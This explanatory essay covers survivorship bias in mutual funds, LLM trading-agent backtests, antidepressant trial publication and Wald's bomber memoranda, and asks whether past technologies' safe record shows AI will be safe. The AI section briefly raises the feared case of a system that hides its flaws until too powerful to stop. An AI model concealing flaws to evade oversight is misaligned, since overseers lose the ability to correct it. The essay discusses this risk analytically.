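# Survivorship bias: Wald's bombers, past technologies and the record of AI forecasts

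## What is survivorship bias, and how much does it distort?

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that remain visible after some filter as if they represented all the cases that entered it. The ten-year returns of today's mutual funds omit funds that closed along the way, and medical journals omit unpublished trials. The missing cases tend to have worse results, so the visible ones look better than the whole group was. The best-known example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage on returning bombers to estimate how vulnerable aircraft were. The idea has since entered debates about artificial intelligence, where it affects how much comfort to take from the record of past technologies and how much credit to give forecasters who turned out right.

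### The arithmetic of a filter

Call all the cases that entered the filter, including those that did not come through, the starting population. Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, then gives the size of the error:

share of survivors with a trait = share of the starting population with the trait × (survival rate with the trait ÷ overall survival rate)

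In symbols, P(T | S) = P(T) × P(S | T) / P(S), where T is having the trait and S is surviving. If cases with the trait survive at the same rate as other cases, the fraction P(S | T) / P(S) equals one and the survivors show the trait in its true proportion. A fire that destroys a random third of a company register, for example, causes no survivorship bias. Losing cases causes bias only when survival depends on what someone is trying to measure, so the same filter can badly distort the answer to one question without affecting the answer to another.

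Suppose that half of 1,000 firms are bold and half are cautious. Of the 500 bold firms, 10 become giants and 490 fail. Of the 500 cautious firms, 2 become giants, 398 do modestly and 100 fail. A business writer who studies the giants will find that 10 of the 12 are bold. The formula gives the same answer if "survival" means becoming a giant, because bold firms make up 50% of the population and become giants at a rate of 2%, against 1.2% overall, and 50% × (2 ÷ 1.2) is 83%. Bold firms did become giants five times as often as cautious ones, but the writer would mislead readers by recommending boldness, because 98% of the bold firms failed, compared with only 20% of the cautious ones.

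Studying all surviving firms instead of only the giants does not remove the bias. The 410 survivors are 10 bold firms, all giants, and 400 cautious firms, 2 of them giants. Suppose a giant is worth 100, a modest firm 10 and a failed firm nothing. The surviving bold firms are then worth 100 on average, and the surviving cautious firms about 10. When failed firms are included, the averages fall to 2 for bold firms and about 8 for cautious ones, which reverses the ranking.

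For averages there is a companion formula, which follows from writing the overall average as a weighted mean of survivors and failures:

survivors' average − true average = share that failed × (survivors' average − failures' average)

The bias is large only if many cases vanished and those cases were very different from the survivors. Researchers can measure both wherever someone has kept a list of the failures, and most of the work in the studies below was finding such a list.

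### An old joke and some neighbouring errors

Cicero told a joke about survivorship bias in 45 BC. In *De Natura Deorum* (Book III, section 89), a friend of the Greek Diagoras, known as the Atheist, shows him votive pictures in Samothrace left by people who had prayed in a storm and reached port safely. The friend takes the pictures as proof that the gods care about human affairs. Diagoras replies that nobody painted the people who were shipwrecked and drowned. Francis Bacon retold the story in *Novum Organum* (1620, Book I, aphorism 46) without naming Diagoras. In his more exact version, the man asks where the pictures are of those who drowned after making their vows.

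Bacon's addition matters because the evidence about prayer comes from the drowned who prayed, not from the drowned in general. If nine sailors in ten pray when the ship begins to break up, and prayer changes nothing, then nine in ten of the saved will have prayed. That proportion is accurate, but it can't show whether prayer helped unless we compare it with the proportion among the drowned.

Bacon used the story to illustrate people's tendency to notice cases that fit a belief and pass over the rest. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, retold it in *The Black Swan* (2007) to emphasize gaps in the record itself. He calls failed cases that leave no trace "silent evidence." Paying closer attention does not reveal these cases, so a visitor who examined every picture in the temple with complete fairness would still be misled.

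Survivorship bias differs from cherry-picking, in which someone who can see the failures leaves them out on purpose. An honest researcher who uses every available record can still commit survivorship bias. It is a type of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about. A telephone poll that reaches mostly retired people has selection bias but not survivorship bias, because no one was eliminated. Publication bias is survivorship bias in which the cases are studies and the filter is the decisions to submit and print them.

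### Mutual funds and trading agents

Finance has the best measurements, since funds report returns until the day they close. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* recounts a calculation by Lipper, a firm that collects fund data. The 568 stock funds in existence in 1986 returned 13.4% that year. By 1996, 24% of those funds had disappeared, and a new calculation using only the remaining funds put the 1986 return at 14.7%. If Lipper weighted the funds equally, the funds that disappeared must have averaged about 5.4 percentage points less in 1986 than those that lasted.

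To measure the bias properly, researchers have to include the funds that closed. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they worked out its return from the terms of the merger. This matters because most funds that disappear do so by merging.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, covers a larger set of funds. It includes all 2,071 known diversified US stock funds from January 1962 to December 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. The closed funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The average survivor earned 0.10% a month more than other funds with the same investment objective, and the average closed fund earned 0.26% less. Leaving out the closed funds, which were 35% of the total, therefore raises the average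 by 35% of that 0.36-point gap, or 0.13 points a month, which is the bias the study reports for averages taken fund by fund.

Averages taken year by year give short-lived funds less weight, and the bias comes out somewhat lower. It also depends on how long a period the sample covers:

| Length of sample | Survivors only, return per year relative to peers | All funds | Bias per year |
|---|---|---|---|
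| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07% |
| 5 years | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66% |
| 15 years | 0.93% | 0.08% | 0.85% |
| 34 years | 1.30% | 0.24% | 1.06% |

The annual bias grows with the length of the sample. Carhart and colleagues attribute this to funds closing after several poor years, and rarely after one. For example, a rule might close a fund if its returns over the past two years add up to less than some threshold. If a fund survives to the end of the sample, its last year's return has been tested once, together with the previous year's. An earlier year's return has been tested twice, once with the year before it and once with the year after. Each test the fund passed makes it more likely that the return was a good one. A longer sample has a larger proportion of returns that were tested twice, so the bias in its average grows and then levels off. If funds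 closed after a single bad year, every return would be tested once and the bias would be the same at any length.

Other estimates are similar in size. Carhart's *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (1997), an earlier paper with the same title, lists 1.4% a year from Malkiel, for funds that had survived ten years, and 0.8% from Brown and Goetzmann. A bias of 1% a year compounds to about 35% over three decades, and it is several times the true margin in the table's second-to-last column.

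Survivorship bias can also distort a record without making it look better. In fund data, it can hide persistence, the tendency of good performers to stay good and bad ones to stay bad. Funds that do badly twice in a row tend to close, while funds that do badly and then recover stay in the data. A sample of survivors therefore contains too many funds whose performance reversed, and Carhart and colleagues found that it shows less persistence than the full set.

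Poorly performing funds still disappear more often than successful ones. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 23% of the US stock funds in the worst-performing quarter were merged or liquidated within the next five years, against 10% of those in the best quarter. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that of the actively managed US large-growth funds that existed twenty years ago, 66% have closed and fewer than 1% beat their passive rivals. These last figures avoid survivorship bias because they include every fund that existed at the start and count only those that both survived and outperformed as successes. Correcting for the bias doesn't change the conclusion here, because active funds trailed even among the survivors. Morningstar, with data to June 30, 2026, found that the median surviving active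 fund had trailed over ten years in all three categories of large US stocks.

The same problem has turned up in tests of AI traders. Several research groups have built agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that read news and company filings and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that the evidence for such agents came from short trials on a handful of stocks. One agent, FinMem, was tested on five stocks over six months, and another, TradingAgents, on three stocks over three months. The stocks chosen tended to be those of companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which are famous because they did well.

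Li and colleagues reran FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They drew the stocks from the S&P 500's members at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the exchange. With five stocks picked at random per window, 91 in all, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. When a rule picked stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent had a higher raw return than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%), but a lower return for the risk it took.

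The study doesn't show how much of the agents' lost advantage was due to survivorship bias, because it lengthened the period, widened the choice of stocks and restored the delisted companies all at once. Its results for buying and holding give a rough idea of how much the choice of stocks can matter, because that strategy involves no skill. Buying and holding Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft returned about 22% a year on average, more than three times the figure for random stocks. But famous winners raise the benchmark's return as well as the agent's, so they can't by themselves explain why an agent seemed to beat the benchmark. With the same four stocks and only the period extended, to two decades, most of the advantage had already gone, and the agents led clearly on annual return only for Tesla. The short trial periods were therefore probably a larger problem than survivorship bias.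 The agents also ran on models of the GPT-4o generation, from 2024, so their returns are a poor guide to what an AI trader could earn in late 2026.

### Firms and managers

Business writing is subject to the same filter, with far worse records of the firms it leaves out. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that managers learn from a biased sample, because they can observe only the organisations that lasted and the press concentrates on the most successful of those. Denrell goes further than the example of the bold and cautious firms, arguing that a risky practice can look beneficial among survivors even if it has no effect on average performance. Denrell and Christina Fang later applied similar reasoning to forecasters.

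Suppose half the firms that adopt a risky practice gain 20 and half lose 20, while half the firms with a safe practice gain 5 and half lose 5. Both groups average zero. If every firm that loses more than 10 goes out of business, the surviving risky firms will all have gained 20, while the safe firms will still average zero. An observer who compares only the surviving firms will conclude, even with accurate data, that the risky practice works. Denrell argues that, for the same reason, firms that put all their resources in one place will seem superior to firms that spread them, and unreliable practices will seem superior to reliable ones.

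In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell came to the idea. A speaker at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs had said they were unusually persistent, carried on after early failures and won support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Popular books similarly advise companies to concentrate on one core business because many successful companies have done so, and Denrell replies that Kodak and Xerox did too. The article also gives a modern example similar to the sailors' vows, which is that all successful executives brush their teeth, though this doesn't explain their success.

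Denrell attributes at least half of the problem, but not all of it, to missing data. Even where records of a failure exist, people describe the same conduct differently depending on how it ended, as vision if the firm prospered and as recklessness if it collapsed. Restoring the failed firms to the sample would not remove this separate error. It makes the bias harder to correct in business than in finance, where a fund's return is a number whether or not the fund survived. Denrell also concedes that a full sample would still contain a lot of noise and luck, so knowing about the bias does not tell anyone what makes firms succeed. Some experts on "best practices" were unmoved by the argument and told Denrell that they hadn't looked at failures because they were interested in success.

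### Medical trials

Without a list that includes unpublished studies, published research is as hard to check for survivorship bias as business advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for drugs, because companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application for approval, state in advance how they will analyse it, and then submit the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants to identify the full set of registered trials, 74 with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each one.

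The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 3 were reported accurately, and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

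Survivorship bias accounts for only part of this gap. Of the positive trials, 97% were published, compared with 69% of all trials. By the formula, truly positive trials therefore made up 51% × (97 ÷ 69), or about 73%, of the published ones. The missing trials thus raised the figure from 51% to 73%. The rest of the increase, to 94%, came from the 11 trials whose published reports emphasised a favourable result and downplayed or omitted the one the trial had set out to measure.

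The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit can be split in the same way. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing trials that use different scales. On the FDA's data, the effect was 0.37 in the published trials, 0.15 in the unpublished ones and 0.31 across all of them. The effect in the journal articles was 0.41. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore inflated the effect by about 0.06, and the way the published trials were reported added about 0.04, for a total exaggeration of 32%. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them, but either way readers saw an inflated effect.

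The distortion is smaller than the contrast between 94% and 51% suggests. With the missing trials included, the antidepressants still beat placebo, but by a quarter less than the published trials indicated. Counting successes exaggerates the distortion because it leaves out any trial that narrowly misses statistical significance, even though that trial's estimate of the effect may be close to the others.

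Turner returned to the subject with Cipriani and other colleagues in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), which covers 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were published with their disappointing results plainly reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journals overstated the effect by 0.05 (0.29 against 0.24), half the earlier amount, and the whole excess came from two of the four drugs. In the years between, medical journals had begun requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law had made registration compulsory for many trials. The researchers think these rules played a major role, though they allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough. The improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain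 because there were only four drugs and no formal test of whether the overstatement differed between the older and newer ones.

When the researchers in the follow-up restricted the comparison to doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration fell to zero, but this result is misleading. The FDA approves doses largely on how well they did in these same trials, so the restriction removes the failures a second time. It also raised the effect in the FDA's own files from 0.24 to 0.33.

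## What did Abraham Wald work out about damaged bombers, and what did later retellings add?

Abraham Wald's papers on damaged bombers are about how to estimate the danger of a hit. In the popular story, American officers plan to armour their bombers where the returning planes have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there did not come back. The story usually leaves out information that his estimates depend on.

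Wald (1902–1950) grew up in a Jewish family in Kolozsvár, now Cluj in Romania, and earned a doctorate in Vienna. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he left for the United States in the summer of 1938, after the Nazi invasion of Austria, and eight of the nine relatives he left behind died at Auschwitz. During the war he worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, a team of statisticians and economists under W. Allen Wallis that answered technical questions for the military. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) lists some of these questions, such as how to mix the ammunition in aircraft machine guns.

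Around 1943 Wald wrote eight memoranda on aircraft damage for the group. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Navy, reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

### Estimating the danger of a hit

Wald wanted to find the probability, q, that a plane survives a hit. Suppose that someone knows how many planes went into combat and how many returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, but not how many hits the lost planes took. The hits on returning planes don't give q directly, because those planes survived every hit they took.

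Wald got round this by imagining that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. Every plane would then have come home with all the hits it was due to receive. Write b_j for the share of planes that would have come home with j hits. With live ammunition, a plane due to receive j hits returns only if it survives all of them. If it survives each one with the same probability q, its chance of returning is q^j. The share of all planes that actually returned with j hits, a_j, is therefore b_j × q^j, which means that b_j = a_j / q^j. Planes that escape every bullet return in either case, so b_0 = a_0, and the other shares must add up to 1 − a_0:

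a_1/q + a_2/q² + … + a_n/qⁿ = 1 − a_0

Here n is the largest number of hits on any returning plane. Everything except q is known, and only one value of q between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation.

The mathematician Bill Casselman found the dummy bullets a little obscure, and in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* (2016) he reaches the same equation by counting backwards. If no plane took more than n hits, every plane that survived its nth hit returned, so dividing the number that returned with n hits by q gives the number that took n hits. Planes that survived hit n − 1 either returned with n − 1 hits or took one more. Adding those two groups and dividing by q gives the number that took at least n − 1 hits. Repeating this step down to one hit gives the number that were hit at least once. That number plus the planes that were never hit must equal the number sent, which is Wald's equation.

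In the fifth memorandum, Wald invents a mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The enemy must have hit 160 planes, the 119 that returned damaged and the 41 that were lost. If q is the chance that a plane survives a hit, the dummy-bullet counts are 68/q, 29/q² and so on, and they should add up to 160. They add up to 143 if q is 0.9, 178 if it is 0.8, and 159 if it is 0.85, Wald's rounded answer. Each hit therefore had about a 15% chance of bringing down the plane.

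The result doesn't depend on how often the enemy hits the planes. In two other missions Wald invented, q is 0.85 when 80% of the planes return without a hit and 0.87 when only 30% do.

The calculation assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, so if some planes crashed because of mechanical failure, it overstates how dangerous hits were. It also assumes that no lost plane would have taken more hits, had it stayed in the air, than the most heavily damaged plane that returned, and that there are enough planes to ignore chance. Wald dropped the last assumption in the sixth memorandum. For a mission of 500 planes and an estimated q of 0.85, he put the 95% confidence limits at 0.80 and 0.91.

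The assumption that earlier hits do not weaken a plane matters more. If each hit may be more dangerous than the one before, many sets of probabilities satisfy the equation, and Wald could only calculate limits. In an example where 380 of 400 planes return, a plane has a 45% chance of surviving five hits if every hit is equally dangerous. If hits may weaken the plane, the lower limit is only 9%. For two hits, both figures are about 72%, so the assumption makes little difference for lightly damaged planes.

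Wald narrowed the range by adding information. In another example, he supposed that a plane's chance of surviving each further hit was between 80% and 90% of its chance of surviving the previous one. Its chance of surviving five hits then lay between 9% and 15%. Fe (*Gone with the Planes*, 2022) regards these calculations as an early case of what economists now call partial identification. This means reporting the range of answers that fit the data and stated assumptions when more than one answer does.

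### Which parts of the plane were vulnerable

To decide where a plane is vulnerable, Wald needed a separate survival probability for each part. Here he used Bayes' rule, with hits as the cases and the loss of the plane as the filter:

chance of surviving a hit on a part = q × (the part's share of hits on returning planes ÷ its share of all hits)

The 359 planes that returned in the example had 202 hits between them. Wald assumed that each part receives hits in proportion to its area as seen from the direction of attack, which gives these results:

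| Part | Share of area | Hits on returning planes | Share of those hits | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 39 | 19.3% | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 78 | 38.6% | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 31 | 15.4% | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 54 | 26.7% | 0.02 |

For the engines, 0.85 × (19.3 ÷ 26.9) is 0.61, so a hit there has a 39% chance of downing the plane. For the fuselage, 0.85 × (38.6 ÷ 34.6) is 0.95, so the chance is 5%.

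The engines are the part to armour here, because they have fewer holes than their size predicts. Armouring the part with the fewest holes would be a mistake, because that part is the fuel system, which has the fewest only because it is small. Its share of the holes matches its size, so a hit there is about as dangerous as an average hit.

The same figures also give the share of fatal hits that fell on each part of the aircraft, although Wald did not calculate it. If 26.9% of all hits land on the engines and 39% of those are fatal, fatal engine hits are about 10.5% of all hits. Fatal hits of every kind are 15% of all hits, so the engines account for about 70% of the losses. The fuselage is larger but accounts for only about 12%. Someone deciding where to put armour would need to know these shares, how dangerous a single hit to each part was, how much the armour weighed and what it could stop.

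All of these numbers depend on the column for area, which did not come from the damage. Wald used a simple case to show that it couldn't have. Suppose a plane has two areas, and all the holes on the returning planes are in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. Both explanations fit the holes, and inspecting more returning planes would not show which is right. Wald concluded that no one can estimate both where hits fall and how deadly they are from the damage to returning planes alone. Where hits fall has to be estimated from something else, such as the known scatter of the enemy's guns, or a trial in which someone fires dummy bullets at a plane and records where they land.

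An officer could therefore have reasonably replied to the Wald of the legend that the engines had few holes because the enemy aimed at the fuselage. If only 19.3% of all hits had landed on the engines, the same 39 holes would mean that an engine hit was no more dangerous than an average one.

Wald returned to this difficulty in the seventh memorandum, because the angle of attack can change during a battle and make the distribution of hits hard to know. He found that data from the returning planes still set an upper limit on the chance that a hit to a given part is fatal. To calculate it, he assumed that hits to that part caused every loss and solved the same equation using only those hits. The arithmetic is simple if each of the 78 fuselage holes was on a different plane. Even if fuselage hits caused all 41 losses, planes survived 78 of 119 fuselage hits, so such a hit had at most about a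 34% chance of being fatal, wherever the enemy aimed. The same calculation for the engines gives at most 51%.

These are only upper limits. An analyst can use the returning planes alone to show that damage to the fuselage is often survivable. Showing that damage to the engines is often fatal, as the popular story claims, requires outside information about where hits fall.

### How the memoranda became a legend

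The memoranda nearly disappeared. Around 1980, while moving out of his house in Rochester, New York, Wallis found a box of loose papers he had collected when the group closed its office in 1946. He took it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy told Casselman that he read everything, decided most of it was not worth keeping, and saved only a package of items by Wald, which he published that July. He then asked Marc Mangel to prepare a version for a journal. Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability* in 1984, and it remains the usual guide to the mathematics. Wald died in a plane crash in India in 1950 and left no account of his own.

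When Casselman looked for the origin of the popular story, he found the memoranda, along with two brief remarks about aircraft vulnerability in Wallis's 1980 memoir of the group. Neither remark named Wald. Casselman concluded that everything else was fiction or, at best, "plausible reconstruction."

He later added a postscript admitting that his indignation had been "overblown." Stephen Stigler, a statistician whose father George had belonged to the group, had pointed him to a short rejoinder that Wallis published in the same journal issue as the memoir. In the passage, which Conversable Economist quotes, Wallis wrote that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald instead assumed "on good evidence" that hits fell uniformly over the planes, so the more vulnerable parts would show fewer hits on the planes that returned.

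Wallis's account is the best evidence for the central part of the story, since he directed the group and remembered both the military's inclination and Wald's reason for disagreeing. Stigler also recalled hearing his father and Wallis discuss the work several times. But Wallis was writing about 37 years later, and in the memoir he joked about how much his memory had declined. He does not describe a confrontation with officers or a change to any aircraft. He also simplifies Wald's method, which works for any known distribution of hits. In the eighth memorandum, for example, Wald assumes that anti-aircraft fire comes from in front and below, and that cannon and machine-gun fire comes from head-on.

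Stigler drew attention to Wallis's remarks in a letter to *Nature* in May 1989, and applied the same reasoning to the fossil record of trilobites. Casselman suggests this letter may have started the later retellings.

Some of those retellings have added details that the evidence doesn't support. The story often comes with a picture of a bomber covered in red dots, which many readers take for Wald's data. A caption in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald's Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* calls the damage hypothetical, describes Wald's report as "not-illustrated" and credits the idea for the picture to Cameron Moll in 2005. But Now I Know's *Seeing is Disbelieving* attributes a before-and-after diagram to Wald, showing the cockpit and tail mostly unharmed. Casselman knows of no evidence that Wald made any sketches. Wald divides a plane into parts in two examples, and neither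 includes the tail as a category.

SOFREP, a military news site, says in an account of the campaign over Europe that Wald and the Allied forces examined B-29 bombers. The B-29 first flew in combat in June 1944, after Wald had begun this work, and fought against Japan. The invented plane in the fifth memorandum has two engines, while the B-29 had four. The blog Random Rants by KC points out that the B-17 and B-24, the heavy bombers that the Americans flew over Europe, also had four.

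The largest claims are that Wald's work saved lives. Outlook India reports that Britain's Royal Air Force armoured its planes on Wald's advice and that losses declined. Nye (2022) makes a similar claim in the title *The mathematician who saved hundreds of flight crews during World War II*. Wallis's rejoinder and Wald's memoranda don't mention anyone moving armour or any crews saved by it. The documented uses of the method came later. DePoy wrote in a note at the front of the memoranda that analysts had applied it to data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

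Outlook India also reports Wald's calculation that the deadliest single hit was a cannon shell in an engine, followed by a hit to the cockpit. Wald did make this calculation in the eighth memorandum, where he extends the method to different enemy weapons, but he used what he calls hypothetical data. In this example, 634 planes attack and 32 are lost. The returning planes have 50 hits from 20-mm cannon, of which 7 are in the engines, compared with about 12 expected from the engines' share of the area. From this Wald calculates a 53% chance that a cannon shell in the engine area destroys the plane. The next most dangerous combination, a machine-gun bullet in the cockpit, has a 19% chance of doing so.

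Casselman slightly overstates the case when he writes that Wald "says nothing about what the military should do to improve things." In the same example, just before his final table, Wald writes that conclusions of this kind "can be used as guides for locating protective armor" and for predicting the losses of future missions. But he was explaining what the method was for. He did not recommend protecting any part of a real aircraft, and could hardly have done so from invented data.

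Any practical advice may have been in another document. Casselman believes the group usually answered the questions it received and left decisions to the military, but in his memoir Wallis lists a note he wrote called *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which Casselman has not found. DePoy kept only Wald's papers from the box, so the lack of any record that the military acted on Wald's results is only weak evidence that it did not. According to Wallis, the US National Archives hold the group's final report and other documents, and a historian might still find the answer there.

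## Does the safe record of past technologies show that AI will be safe?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often point to earlier technologies that caused alarm and turned out well. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (a16z, June 6, 2023) that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar argument in a public debate in Toronto on June 22. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended it. LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing and the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once expected train passengers to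 be unable to breathe at 50 km/h.

Neither of them set out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. Therefore, people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

This is the argument from overestimation. Andreessen doesn't rely on it alone, and concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes.

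Some critics reject the comparison between AI and earlier inventions. Bengio said in the debate that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, and LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. Andreessen (2023) describes AI as "controlled by people, like any other technology." The survivorship bias objection is to the claim that people usually overestimate risks, and it would apply even if AI were an ordinary invention.

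### Where the examples come from

Andreessen and LeCun both cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper articles about the dangers of new inventions. A guest essay in Daily Maverick calls the articles "amusing in hindsight." A warning is amusing in hindsight only if it proved wrong. Someone who said in the 1930s that airships were too dangerous for passengers was right, so nobody would put that warning in such a collection. Tobacco and leaded petrol are also missing. Too few people worried about them early on, and they harmed millions.

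Suppose people had issued 100 warnings about new technologies and 30 had proved right. A collection of the wrong ones would contain the other 70. If 70 had proved right, it would contain 30. Every warning in the collection would be wrong in both cases, so a reader could not tell from it how often warnings are wrong. The collection is good evidence that people often panic about technologies that turn out to be safe, but the argument that AI will be safe depends on the share of frightening technologies that turn out to be safe.

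The technologies themselves are also a selected sample. Writing, printing, trains and computers come to mind because people still use them, and people tend to give up technologies they find too dangerous, as they did with passenger airships. Some dangerous technologies stay in use because their benefits outweigh the harm. Cars are on Andreessen's list of things that people panicked about, and road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

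People who worry about AI sometimes argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But experts who called perpetual motion machines impossible were right. An example like Rutherford's can refute someone who is certain that dangerous AI is impossible, but few people are. For such examples to support a broader conclusion, Russell would have to show that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong, and LeCun would have to show that false alarms are more common than dangers that people ignored.

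Even if LeCun could show this, the conclusion would be weaker than it sounds. Suppose that 5 technologies in every 100 are very dangerous, and that people panic about all 5 of them and about 90 of the 95 safe ones. Then about 95% of panics are false alarms, but a technology people panic about has a 5 in 95 chance of being very dangerous. That is 5.3%, slightly higher than the 5% for technologies in general. Learning that people panic about almost everything is therefore a reason to ignore the panic, but not to think the danger is lower than it was before anyone panicked. A 5% chance of a very large disaster might still be too high.

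### What a full count would have to settle

A fair test would list all the technologies that people warned about, including those where they were right. Some people who worry about AI have called for such a dataset, after asking around and finding none. They want it to record who gave each warning and whether the reasoning would have stood up to scrutiny at the time. A warning from the engineers building a technology may deserve more weight than one from a newspaper columnist. Neither side has yet produced this dataset, so the claim that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies remains a guess.

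The cases on the list will be hard to sort. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, and the day passed with little disruption. The Y2K bug is now often cited as a foolish panic, but the software fault was real, and people fixed it because of the warnings. If warnings lead people to prevent the harm, the most useful ones will look like false alarms afterwards. Y2K doesn't clearly belong in either column, because we can't easily tell how much would have gone wrong without the repairs.

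Other warnings came partly true. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 reviews the usual examples and argues that most of the predicted changes happened. Writing did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory, coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* adds that for about three decades before the 1840s, British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. The blogger offers little evidence for some claims, such as that television destroyed people's ability to read difficult books, and thinks the benefits were worth it in the end. But the essay does show that LeCun's examples support his case poorly, because a technology can spread everywhere and still do much of the harm its opponents feared.

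Few of these fears were about the end of the world, either. Some Victorian doctors thought the shaking of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead electric wires after several people died from touching them. A closer match is the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but physicists agreed the machine was safe, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether AI is. The best example for the sceptics may be "grey goo," a swarm of tiny self-copying machines. Some technologists in the early 2000s expected the technology within about ten years and proposed strict international controls. It has not arrived, and some of the same people went on to warn about AI.

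A full count of past technologies might well favour the optimists. Most inventions are harmless, and even most of the powerful ones have done more good than harm. Defenders of the argument can also explain this record by pointing out that early steam boilers exploded and early engines caught fire, and that engineers learned from each accident until accidents became rare. LeCun made this point in an interview with The Hub before the debate, saying that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem" and that demanding a solution now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930.

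This is a better argument than the list of failed warnings because it gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. But trial and error works only if people notice the failures and survive them. The people who fear AI most worry about a system that hides its flaws until it is too powerful to stop, leaving no second attempt. Past technologies can't settle whether this could happen, since trial and error made them safe only because people could survive their early failures.

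None of this shows that AI is dangerous. It would be the same mistake to pick out airships, leaded petrol and asbestos and conclude that AI, as another new technology, will probably do great harm.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Even a complete dataset of past technologies would include none that killed everyone, however large the risk was, because nobody would be alive to compile it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can collect evidence only where they exist. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the point to the long list of failed predictions of doom.

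Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out the effect for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves observers on 50. Observers also live on the 500 planets that it missed. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. In general the share is

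PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is the formula for survivors with a trait, where the trait is having gone through the catastrophe. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate, and the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

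Ćirković and colleagues see a possible sign of this effect in the Earth's craters. Few large craters are young, as they would expect if a recent giant impact would have prevented humans from existing. But giant impacts are rare, so few would fall in any short recent period anyway. Ćirković and colleagues also limit their claim to hazards whose frequency people estimate mainly from the Earth's own past. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids with telescopes, and what they find doesn't depend on whether earlier asteroids hit the Earth.

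### Whether survival counts as evidence

In this model, only 9% of survivors would find the catastrophe in their past. The dispute is about what survivors who don't know P should conclude from their history.

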